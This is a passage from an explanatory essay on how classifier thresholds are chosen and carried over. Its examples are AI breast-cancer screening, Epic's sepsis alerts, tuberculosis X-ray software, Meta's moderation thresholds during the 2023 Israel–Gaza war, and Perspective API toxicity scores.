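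The Aberdeen researchers did not measure the harm of either error. They judged Mia against the existing service and the British recall limit of 9%, which it still exceeded after calibration. But they clearly showed that the same version of Mia gave higher scores to similar women after the machines began processing images differently. A change in the base rate could not have tripled the recall rate, because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer.

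The same thing could happen elsewhere in Britain. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines, most of those in the national programme, and found a range of image-processing versions and settings. The auditors did not run any AI on the images, so they don't know how many of these differences would affect a given AI product.

### Google's system in London

A threshold can also become outdated in the hospitals that supplied the data for it. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's system on past records of 115,973 women from five English services, with a separate threshold for each service. The system recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader, and detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54.

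The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites belonging to two of these services in the winter of 2023 to 2024, without letting it influence patients' care. The starting thresholds came from data collected around 2016. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. The researchers wanted the system's recall rate to be within 2 percentage points of the first reader's, so they raised both thresholds.

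In the second period, the system recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second, while the first readers recalled 4.7% at both. The first service just met the target, and the second was still more than 3 points over it. The first service's adjusted threshold would also have missed the target if its readers had continued to recall 3.8%, because the target moved with the readers' recall rate.

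The system ranked individual breasts as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Kelly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the excess recalls, including newer X-ray machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. More selective readers would change the comparison but not the system's scores. The older data support the first explanation, because the system had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Mia recalled far too many women in Scotland on the same model. The study can't show how much each change contributed. Only 73 women in the London trial had a cancer that screening detected.

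The researchers relied on recall rates because cancer outcomes would take years to arrive. Nearly all the women are healthy, so the recall rate is a quick measure of false alarms, but it gives almost no information about missed cancers. The researchers expressed the costs of error as workload, through the 2-point margin and a limit on how many cases would go to arbitration, and nobody estimated the harm to patients.

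Replacing a human reader can also change the trade-off for particular groups. Human readers recall more women on a first visit, when there are no earlier images to compare, and British targets allow a referral rate 2.3 times as high for these women. Google's system uses only the current images. In the older data, it recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, against 11.8% for the first human reader, even though it recalled more women overall. It found at least as many cancers in this group, so the lower recall rate seems to have been an improvement.

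### A threshold for each X-ray machine

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared three mammography machines within one Swiss screening programme. They ran a commercial AI product that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 on 22,673 examinations. Screening detected cancer in 115 women, and another 15 had a cancer that appeared within the following year. The researchers chose one threshold for all the machines and then a separate one for each.

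| Machine | Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | Cancers caught | Machine's own threshold | Flagged | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| All three | 18.6% | 83.8% | – | 12.7% | 85.4% |

Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged examinations by almost a third and caught two more cancers. But the product still performed poorly on images from the Philips machine, where human readers had found 94.3% of the cancers. Screen-detected cancers had a median score of 28 on that machine, compared with 75 on the Siemens machine and 74 on the GE machine. Lowering the threshold enough to catch all of them on the Philips machine would also have flagged many more healthy women. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the product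 altogether.

Each threshold was chosen to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common rule known as the Youden index. The rule includes no explicit costs, but it minimises expected cost only when the cost of a missed cancer divided by the cost of a false alarm equals the number of healthy women for every woman with cancer. That number was 173 in the whole Swiss sample, 158 for the Siemens machine and 244 for the GE machine. The separate thresholds therefore imply, probably unintentionally, that a missed cancer is about 1.5 times as bad, relative to a false alarm, on the GE machine as on the Siemens machine.

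The exact thresholds are uncertain because the GE figures are based on 21 cancers and the Philips figures on 35, and because the researchers tested the thresholds on the same examinations they had used to choose them. Each site also used only one machine at a time, so some of the differences could come from the sites. After adjusting for age, breast density and medical history, the average Philips score was still about 10 points below the others, so the machine itself probably affects the scores.

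AI may also rank mammograms poorly in a new screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI working alone and found an average AUC of 0.890. It estimated that the AUC in a further study could fall anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960. At the lower end of that range, changing the threshold would not be enough, because it would not improve the ranking.

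### Sepsis alerts and Epic's first model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites an early outside test on admitted patients, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

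Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The hospitals used Epic's recommended threshold, a score of 6 out of 100. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits. They caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and 7.6% of the alerts were correct.

Those figures depend heavily on the time window used to judge the alerts. Over the whole hospital stay, the alerts caught 41% of cases and 31% of the alerts were correct, because 1,703 patients whose alerts had counted as false did have sepsis at some other time. However, about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

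The Houston study differed from Epic's development data in both its patients and its definition of sepsis. The Houston patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and relatively poor. Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences probably explain much of the shortfall, but they did not report the model's accuracy by race. Their study shows that the recommended threshold worked badly in Houston, but not how much of the failure came from the scores, the base rate or the definition.

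### Four health systems and four thresholds

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For each system, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

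| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Other patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first in every system, but most flags were still false because few patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, about 18 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 982, or 39 people, so there were nearly four false flags for every correct one. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon and the error rates had stayed the same, about half of the flags would have been correct.

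The base rate does not explain all of the differences between hospitals. Sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan as at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of Michigan's flags were correct because the model flagged patients without sepsis at four times the rate there. Wong and colleagues point out that the model did better where more cases began in the emergency department and worse in specialist centres with complicated patients, but they did not design the study to test these explanations.

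The required score ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alerts using Michigan's. All four had already fine-tuned the model locally, so fine-tuning did not put their scores on a common scale. Nobody ran the untuned model for comparison, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning moved the four thresholds closer together or further apart.

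The researchers chose the 60% target to compare the systems, not to reflect anyone's error costs. Two hospitals with identical scores and base rates could still reasonably choose different thresholds if one used flags to add patients to a watchlist and the other used them to prompt antibiotics.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

The figures in the table count each hospital visit once, using the time the score first crossed the threshold. But Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff may see several alerts for one patient. Wong and colleagues therefore also treated every score as a separate prediction, with the same thresholds, and checked whether sepsis followed within a certain time.

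When a high score counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 4 hours, 2% to 4% of high scores were correct, and staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 of them to find one true case. They would have to evaluate 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit, and 4 to 8 if sepsis could follow at any time before discharge. Changing the prediction window changes the base rate, as it did for the heart monitor that switched from whole admissions to five-minute windows. A patient is less likely to develop sepsis in any particular four hours than at some point during a stay.

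Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison for 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. They used the version without local fine-tuning and the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. The AUC was 0.86 when measured by patient and 0.62 when measured by prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

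Part of the gap comes from how the patient count works. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the 8 hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarm. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them. Tuttle and colleagues argue that these choices make the AUC look better than the performance doctors experience.

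Their own method is strict in a different way, because they calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. The model therefore could not raise its score just by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely. This and the lack of local fine-tuning may partly explain why their figure is so much lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found for a 12-hour limit. To plan staffing, a hospital needs the number of alerts, but it can reasonably use the patient count to decide which patients to watch throughout a stay.

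Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to reduce the alert burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an 8-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm could suppress a later, useful alert. Adding a silencing rule therefore changes the operating point even when the model itself is unchanged.

The threshold of 25 also worked very differently across age groups. Among patients under 34, it caught 35% of sepsis cases and flagged 0.8% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% and flagged 32%. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, but 13.7% of their flags were correct, compared with 22.9% in the younger group, because the much higher false-positive rate outweighed the higher base rate.

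### Three versions of one tuberculosis program

Tuberculosis programmes use AI to decide who needs a laboratory test. Staff take a chest X-ray, the software scores it, and people who score above the threshold provide sputum. One widely used product, CAD4TB, gives scores from 0 to 100, and its maker updates it about once a year. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three successive versions on the same X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, of whom 99 had a positive sputum test.

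| Version | AUC | Median score | Threshold closest to a radiologist's sensitivity | Cases missed at a threshold of 40 | People sent for testing at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 28 | 40 | 20.2% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 35 | 47 | 11.1% | 45.9% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 11 | 20 | 33.3% | 10.3% |

This comparison isolates a change in scores better than any of the hospital studies above because the people, X-rays and laboratory results were identical, so neither the base rate nor the costs could have changed. A programme that moved from version 5 to version 7 and kept its threshold of 40 would have tested about 1,650 fewer people and missed 13 more of the 99 known cases. Its managers would have noticed the savings immediately but might never have learned about the missed cases.

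Fehr and colleagues chose the thresholds of 40, 47 and 20 to match the sensitivity of one senior radiologist, about 81%, and the thresholds are best only in that sense. They used this standard because no threshold in any version met the World Health Organization's targets for both sensitivity and specificity. A programme with more money for testing would want lower thresholds in all three versions.

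An update can improve how well a model ranks people by risk and still require a new threshold. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared versions 6 and 7 on 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho. The AUC rose from 0.83 in version 6 to 0.87 in version 7, but the threshold that caught 90% of cases fell from 52 to 21.

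Version 7 also seems to depend more on the X-ray equipment. Across five X-ray systems, the threshold for 90% sensitivity ranged from 51 to 54 in version 6 and from 7 to 39 in version 7. Some of that spread must be chance, since one system had only 17 cases, and the systems were also used in different places on different patients. But version 6 was tested on the same small samples and the same patients, so these factors probably don't explain all of the difference between the versions. A programme that used one threshold everywhere because this worked with version 6 could have made serious errors by doing the same with version 7, even though version 7 is more accurate.

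*Beyond overall accuracy*, a 2026 review, describes an update to Lunit, a competitor of CAD4TB, that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so more than three quarters of people without tuberculosis would have gone on to a laboratory test.

### Twelve products in South Africa

Thresholds also don't carry over between products or populations. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, tested 12 commercial products on X-rays of 774 South Africans, a third of whom had tuberculosis. The two best products, Lunit and Nexus, had almost the same AUC (0.902 and 0.897). But to catch 90% of cases, Lunit needed a threshold of 0.07 and Nexus needed 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, which some makers recommend, Nexus caught 89% of cases, but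 two other products caught fewer than half.

Published thresholds were just as unreliable. In an earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB, a threshold of 50 caught 90% of cases, but in South Africa it caught 64%. Another study had reported thresholds that caught more than 95% of cases for three products, but they caught between 66% and 83% in South Africa. Most people in the study that reported those thresholds were 55 or older, and fewer than 1% had HIV, compared with at least 18% of the South African sample.

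A change in base rate alone does not change sensitivity, so people with tuberculosis must have scored lower in South Africa. Qin and colleagues could not determine why. All but one of the products performed worse in older people than in young people. They also tended to be less accurate for people with HIV, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Different thresholds for men and women

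In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) asked whether one threshold suits everyone, even within a single programme. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR, a product which gives a score from 0 to 1. For most of the study, they asked everyone who scored at least 0.1 for a sputum sample. For each group, they found the score at which 1% or 2% of people would test positive.

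| Group | Score at which 1% test positive | Score at which 2% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

Sex and age affect the threshold for different reasons. Sex matters mainly because the base rate differs. Tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women, so a man needs less evidence from the X-ray to reach the same probability of disease. The base rate varied little with age, but older people were almost three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray, probably because of other lung conditions. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of tuberculosis in an older person.

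At the same false-positive rate, separate thresholds caught 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65. This small gain was barely distinguishable from chance, and in several of the researchers' other comparisons it was not distinguishable. Using separate thresholds would take almost no extra effort, however, because a programme already knows each person's age and sex. Sung and colleagues want the result confirmed in other populations.

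### How the price of a test sets the threshold

The columns for 1% and 2% represent different budgets. If people at a given score have a 2% chance of testing positive, a programme must test 50 of them to find one case. At 1% it must test 100. A programme that will pay up to V to find one more case, at a price of c per test, should therefore test anyone whose probability of disease is at least

$$p = \frac{c}{V}$$

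Suppose a programme will pay up to $500 to find a case of tuberculosis. If each test costs $10, the threshold for testing is a 2% chance of disease, which under the rule from decision theory means that missing a case is 49 times as bad as running a needless test. If the price falls to $5, the threshold falls to 1% and the ratio rises to 99. The right cutoff score for a young man in Uganda then drops from 0.47 to 0.11, even though the disease, the patients and the software haven't changed. In the Ugandan data, moving from the 2% to the 1% threshold raised the share of cases caught from 76.9% to 85.1%, and the share of people without tuberculosis who would need a test from 3.9% to 9.0%.

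Many programmes are constrained by the number of tests they can run rather than by the price of a test. Qin and colleagues modelled 9,000 people, 2% of them with tuberculosis, in a place that could test only one person in ten. With those 900 tests, Lunit, the best product, would catch 75% of the 180 cases, or about 135. At its threshold for 90% sensitivity, it would catch about 162 but need roughly 3,000 tests. Each extra case would take about 80 more tests. A manager who thinks that is too many should accept the lower sensitivity, even though the World Health Organization's target is 90%.

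A TB screening programme in Manila adjusted its threshold to match its testing capacity. According to *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026), staff began with a threshold of 25 and found after two weeks that they were referring 37.5% of people for testing. The programme could handle 35%, so they raised the threshold to 28, which would have reduced referrals to 32.9%. The change was based on only 88 people, among whom the two thresholds differed by four referrals, but referral rates still stayed between 32% and 34% over the following months.

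A cap on referrals is a version of the rate-driven method from the section on decision theory, and it ignores the base rate. If tuberculosis became more common, more people would score highly, and a programme with a fixed cap would have to raise its threshold when more of those people were ill. The choice of threshold also depends on the purpose of screening. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* is an earlier paper on the South African screening programme that Fehr and colleagues studied. It predicts that cost will lead public health services to choose a threshold that matches an expert radiologist, and it recommends a lower one for research programmes that want to find subtle cases.

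### Cases that nobody looked for

All these sensitivity figures depend on knowing who had the disease, and researchers often don't test people the software classed as healthy. In Uganda, 83% of people scored below 0.1 and had no sputum test. Based on another Ugandan study, Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. On that assumption, qXR had an AUC of 0.92 and detected 79% of cases at its maker's recommended threshold of 0.5. With an assumed rate of 0.3%, or 2 more people in every 1,000, the AUC was 0.83 and the software detected 66% of cases.

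The survey behind the 12-product comparison tested people only if they had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Qin and colleagues say that their estimates of both sensitivity and specificity are therefore probably too high. This is likely for sensitivity, because the survey missed cases with clear X-rays and no symptoms. But Sung and colleagues argue more convincingly that the specificity estimate is too low for the whole population, because the survey left out healthy people with clear X-rays, whom the software classifies most easily.

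In the comparison of CAD4TB versions, version 5 had helped to select people for testing. Someone with tuberculosis but no symptoms who scored below its cutoff would not have been tested, so the missed case would not have been counted. This may have made version 5 look better relative to its successors. It can't explain the shift in median scores, because the researchers calculated those for everyone.

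Long follow-up reduces the problem in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months of records and found that Google's system flagged 54% of all cancers that appeared in that time, compared with 44% for the first reader. When they counted only the cancers found by the original screening, the system's sensitivity was 91%. The Swiss study followed women for one year, so its sensitivity figures are not comparable with either of these.

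Sepsis alerts can change the records that researchers use to evaluate them. The usual definition counts sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses untreated cases, and an alert can look correct because it prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after a new model replaced the old one, which suggests that the switch had little effect of this kind, although the old model had already been sending alerts. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by studying scores that staff never saw, but such a study can't show how staff would have responded or whether a different threshold would have helped any patient.

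The most direct way to find missed cases is to test people who score below the threshold. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends that pilot programmes test everyone's sputum before choosing a threshold. About 1% of participants in the South African programme had a positive result, so testing everyone would have taken roughly 100 tests for every case found.

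## Records of threshold changes in content moderation

A tuberculosis programme can find the cases its software misses by testing everyone. Outsiders can't check a social media company this way, because the company holds the posts, scores and thresholds. They rely on company statements, documents leaked by staff and the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals against moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. These records contain hardly any error rates, but they sometimes include a company's reasons for choosing a threshold, which the medical studies rarely did.

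### Meta's comment filters in October 2023

Soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that managers at Meta tightened the automatic filters. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again, but only there.

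A letter that Senator Warren's office sent to Meta that December repeats the article's figures. Meta normally hid a comment if its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' summary of the article, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the first cut had worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. A Meta spokesperson said that more of the Palestinians' comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories to match the results elsewhere.

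Some employees objected. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, and one employee wrote in an internal forum that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed". The BBC's December 2024 article *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages in which an engineer worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users".

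The change is well documented: two news organisations saw internal documents, and Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened its moderation of Palestinians' comments. The percentages are less certain because they all come from the Journal. The senator's letter and Ynetnews took them from there, and the BBC gives no numbers.

### What the new thresholds implied

If the scores were calibrated, the threshold rule from decision theory turns each setting into a cost ratio. The last column of the table instead uses the base-rate formula, assuming that the error costs stayed the same and that the scores still reflected the prewar mix of comments.

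| Threshold | Cost of leaving up a hateful comment, if wrongly hiding a comment costs 1 | Harmless share of comments that score exactly at the threshold | Rise in the odds of a hateful comment that would justify the cut from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 20% | – |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 6 times |
| 25% | 3 | 75% | 12 times |

If the thresholds reflect error costs, Meta at first treated wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad as leaving a hateful one visible. Within two weeks, it was treating leaving a hateful comment visible as three times as bad as wrongly hiding one, at least when the commenter was Palestinian. Treating missed comments as more harmful is easy to defend when, as Ynetnews reports, Hamas supporters were mocking dead and kidnapped Israelis. It is harder to explain why the same comment should do twice as much harm if it comes from Ramallah instead of Beirut.

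Meta explained the change in terms of base rates. A calibrated score already takes the base rate into account, so a rise in hateful comments would push more of them above 80% without any change in the threshold. If the scores were out of date, however, they would understate the risk, and a lower threshold would be right. Cutting it from 80% to 25% would then require a twelvefold rise in the odds that a comment was hateful. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold rise in the number of comments, but the base rate would not have changed if harmless comments grew as fast as hateful ones.

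The filters may also have ranked Palestinian comments badly. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools had performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect. If hateful comments in the dialect got scores that were too low, a lower threshold would catch more of them. But if the scores barely separated hateful comments from harmless ones, a lower threshold would mostly hide more of both. Meta could have found out which was the case by asking speakers of the dialect to label a few hundred comments with scores between 25% and 80%. None of the published accounts mentions such a test.

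Meta deliberately fitted its threshold to the setting, which the Scottish breast-screening service could do only after its supplier's preset had failed. But Meta's stated target, to match its results in other regions, concerned only the hateful comments that got through, so a company could meet it while hiding any number of harmless comments.

Users' complaints don't help much in counting those mistakes. In December 2023, Human Rights Watch described 1,050 cases in which it judged that Meta had wrongly removed or suppressed content about Israel and Palestine. All but one involved support for Palestine. The organisation had asked the public for examples of any viewpoint, and it warns that the cases may not reflect the overall distribution. Meta cited its spam rule most often in these cases. The Oversight Board lists four policies for which Meta lowered its removal thresholds, covering graphic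 violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Spam isn't among them, so many of the mistakes probably had a cause other than the lower thresholds.

The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) reports an error that looks more like the result of an over-sensitive comment filter. Meta acknowledged hiding some flag comments in "offensive" contexts, but no public record connects those comments to the 25% threshold.

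The BBC found that engagement with 20 Palestinian news organisations on Facebook fell by 77% in the year after the attack, while it rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. A different threshold might explain the fall on Facebook, which Instagram's comment filters can't. According to Human Rights Watch, Meta announced on 13 October 2023 that a lower level of suspicion would be enough for it to stop recommending a post. Meta told the BBC that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and denied deliberately suppressing any voice.

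### The video from Al-Shifa hospital

Meta also lowered its thresholds for automatically removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 reports that Meta did this because graphic posts were surging and human reviewers were in short supply, and that it chose to put safety first even though this meant removing more harmless posts.

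In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. Meta's system removed it without human review for breaking the rules on graphic violence. When the user appealed, the system rejected the appeal, also without human review, because the classifiers indicated high confidence in a violation.

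Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) calls the removal of the video an error. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, which Meta's rules prohibited. Meta also concluded that the user was raising awareness, so the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if organs were visible.

The lower threshold may not have caused this error. The Oversight Board says only that it "may have" made matters worse, and the high confidence at the appeal suggests that the system might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The Board also found that Meta's automated systems did not seem able to put a warning screen on a graphic video that condemns violence. If so, the classifier detected gore, but the decision depended on why somebody had posted the video, and changing the threshold could not have supplied that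 information.

The case is better evidence of how long an emergency setting can last, because Meta still had not restored its old thresholds on 11 December, nine weeks after the attack. The Board argued that the situation had changed by the time the user posted the video. In the first days, attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities. By November, journalists had little access to Gaza and the internet there was unreliable, so removing a witness's video by mistake did more harm.

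The weighting of errors that Meta chose for the first days of a crisis still applied to decisions in a later phase, when the posts and the costs were different. Nobody had moved the classifier to a new country or task, so a cost asymmetry can be inherited over time in one place. Meta could reply that the war was still going on and graphic posts were still arriving, and the Board's decision contains no figures that would settle the point.

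In a reply to a UN working group, Meta said it tries to keep such measures time-limited because they can restrict harmless or even helpful content. It told the BBC in December 2024 that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but it didn't say when, so the old thresholds could have returned at any point in the intervening year.

According to the Journal, as quoted in the senator's letter, Meta had used similar measures in earlier wars and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A ready-made set of emergency settings lets a company act within days, but the mix of posts and the costs of error differ from one crisis to the next.

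### One wrong entry in a bank of images

Meta also removes posts by matching them against Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of images and videos that staff have already found to break the rules. A match requires no new judgement about the post, so the first reviewer's decision applies to every copy, whatever the caption.

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man, drawn to resemble the national police crest. Meta removed it 16 months later because someone had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of images to be removed automatically. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won, yet Meta left it in the bank until the case reached the Board.

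All the appeals behind the 98% concerned one picture, so the figure is not an error rate for the bank. The Board found that Meta didn't measure how accurate its banks were for each policy, so the company couldn't have known whether the cartoon was a rare mistake. The case does show that Meta had the evidence it needed but no procedure for connecting successful appeals to the bank entry that had caused them.

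Copying doesn't by itself change the cost ratio, because a correct entry catches every copy of a harmful image just as a wrong entry removes every copy of a harmless one. But more copies raise the stakes of each decision, so it makes sense to pay for a second reviewer before adding a popular image to a bank. The Board also recommended that frequent successful appeals trigger a new review after an image has been added. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for patterns in false positives.

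An entry in a bank of banned content can become outdated even if it was correct when added. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision concerns a video of kidnappers driving away with a woman on 7 October 2023. Meta had put the video in such a bank, and its system removed a copy that a user had posted to condemn the attack. The Board agreed with the initial ban because it protected the hostages' dignity and denied publicity to the attackers. Then the hostages' families and the Israeli government began sharing such footage to raise awareness.

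Meta started to allow the footage around 20 October, but only from accounts that receive extra human review, and extended the exception to everyone on 16 November. The Oversight Board thought Meta should have acted sooner. Image matching alone could not have detected the difference, because the footage was the same and only people's reasons for posting it had changed.

Meta reduced the harm of mistaken matches by withholding strikes, the penalty points that can lead to a suspended account. When each mistaken match does less harm, a more aggressive system is easier to justify. In the Al-Shifa decision, the Board accepted that withholding strikes helps but said it wasn't enough, because the public still loses the information in the post.

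### A toxicity score built for comment sections

A classifier that many organisations share can spread one set of assumptions much further than a single company's filter. Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores how "toxic" text is. Its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive somebody out of a discussion. The page suggests using the score to give commenters feedback, help moderators and let readers filter what they see.

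A Perspective score of 0.8 is an estimate that about 8 in 10 people would find the comment toxic. It does not measure how badly the comment would hurt them. Perspective's guidance to social scientists was to use thresholds of 0.7 and above, but the right threshold depends on what happens to the text after it is scored.

Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to software for news sites, describes a default threshold of 0.8. Someone whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, a human moderator decides whether to publish it. A false positive therefore irritates and delays the commenter, and takes a little of the moderator's time.

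Which posts get flagged depends on the choice of attribute as well as the threshold. According to documentation for a plugin from Discourse, which makes forum software, Perspective's standard toxicity model would flag a post that uses a swear word in telling a friend that the writer loves him, but the severe toxicity model would not.

Other developers used Perspective to filter training text for language models. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025) keeps text that scores up to 0.5 by default and drops the rest. It therefore discards text automatically at a lower score than the threshold in Coral's tool, which is backed by a human moderator.

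Filtering out some harmless text could be reasonable, because a training set may contain billions of sentences and losing one harmless sentence does almost no damage. The losses matter more when they fall mainly on one kind of text. Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2021 that basic methods for making language models less toxic, including filtering their training data, improved the automatic toxicity scores. But the resulting models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after these methods were used. People whose text a developer drops from a training set usually never find out, so they can't complain as the writers of wrongly flagged comments could.

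Researchers then used the same classifier to grade the finished models. RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, gives a language model the beginnings of sentences and uses Perspective to score its continuations. A continuation counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or above. If Perspective gives a harmless dialect toxicity scores that are too high, a developer who filters with Perspective removes much of that dialect from the training data. The model then writes less of the dialect and gets a better grade because of the filter's mistake. Only a different measure, such as human ratings, could reveal that mistake.

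The thresholds also changed in meaning over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without keeping its scores on a fixed scale, so scores from different years were not necessarily comparable. In 2023, Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the models in HELM, a widely used set of language model tests, and the ranking of the models changed. The tuberculosis programmes that used CAD4TB faced the same problem after updates, but they could see which version they were running.

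Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active only until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't offer direct help with migration. Each remaining user will need a replacement. A site that carries its threshold of 0.8 over to a different classifier would repeat the old mistake, because the same threshold can produce very different error rates when the scores change, as the experiments with guardrail classifiers showed. Old results will also become harder to check, because researchers will no longer be able to run new text through the model that produced them.

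### Meta asks for more confidence in 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that its systems would require much higher confidence before removing content. Meta would focus automatic detection on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would wait for somebody to report a post. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, acknowledged that the company would catch less of the harmful content as a result.

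Kaplan gave a rare estimate of false positives at Meta, which was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. He thought one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 80% to 90%. Many medical alerts have a far lower value, but at 2 million removals a day, this error rate would still mean 200,000 to 400,000 wrongful removals.

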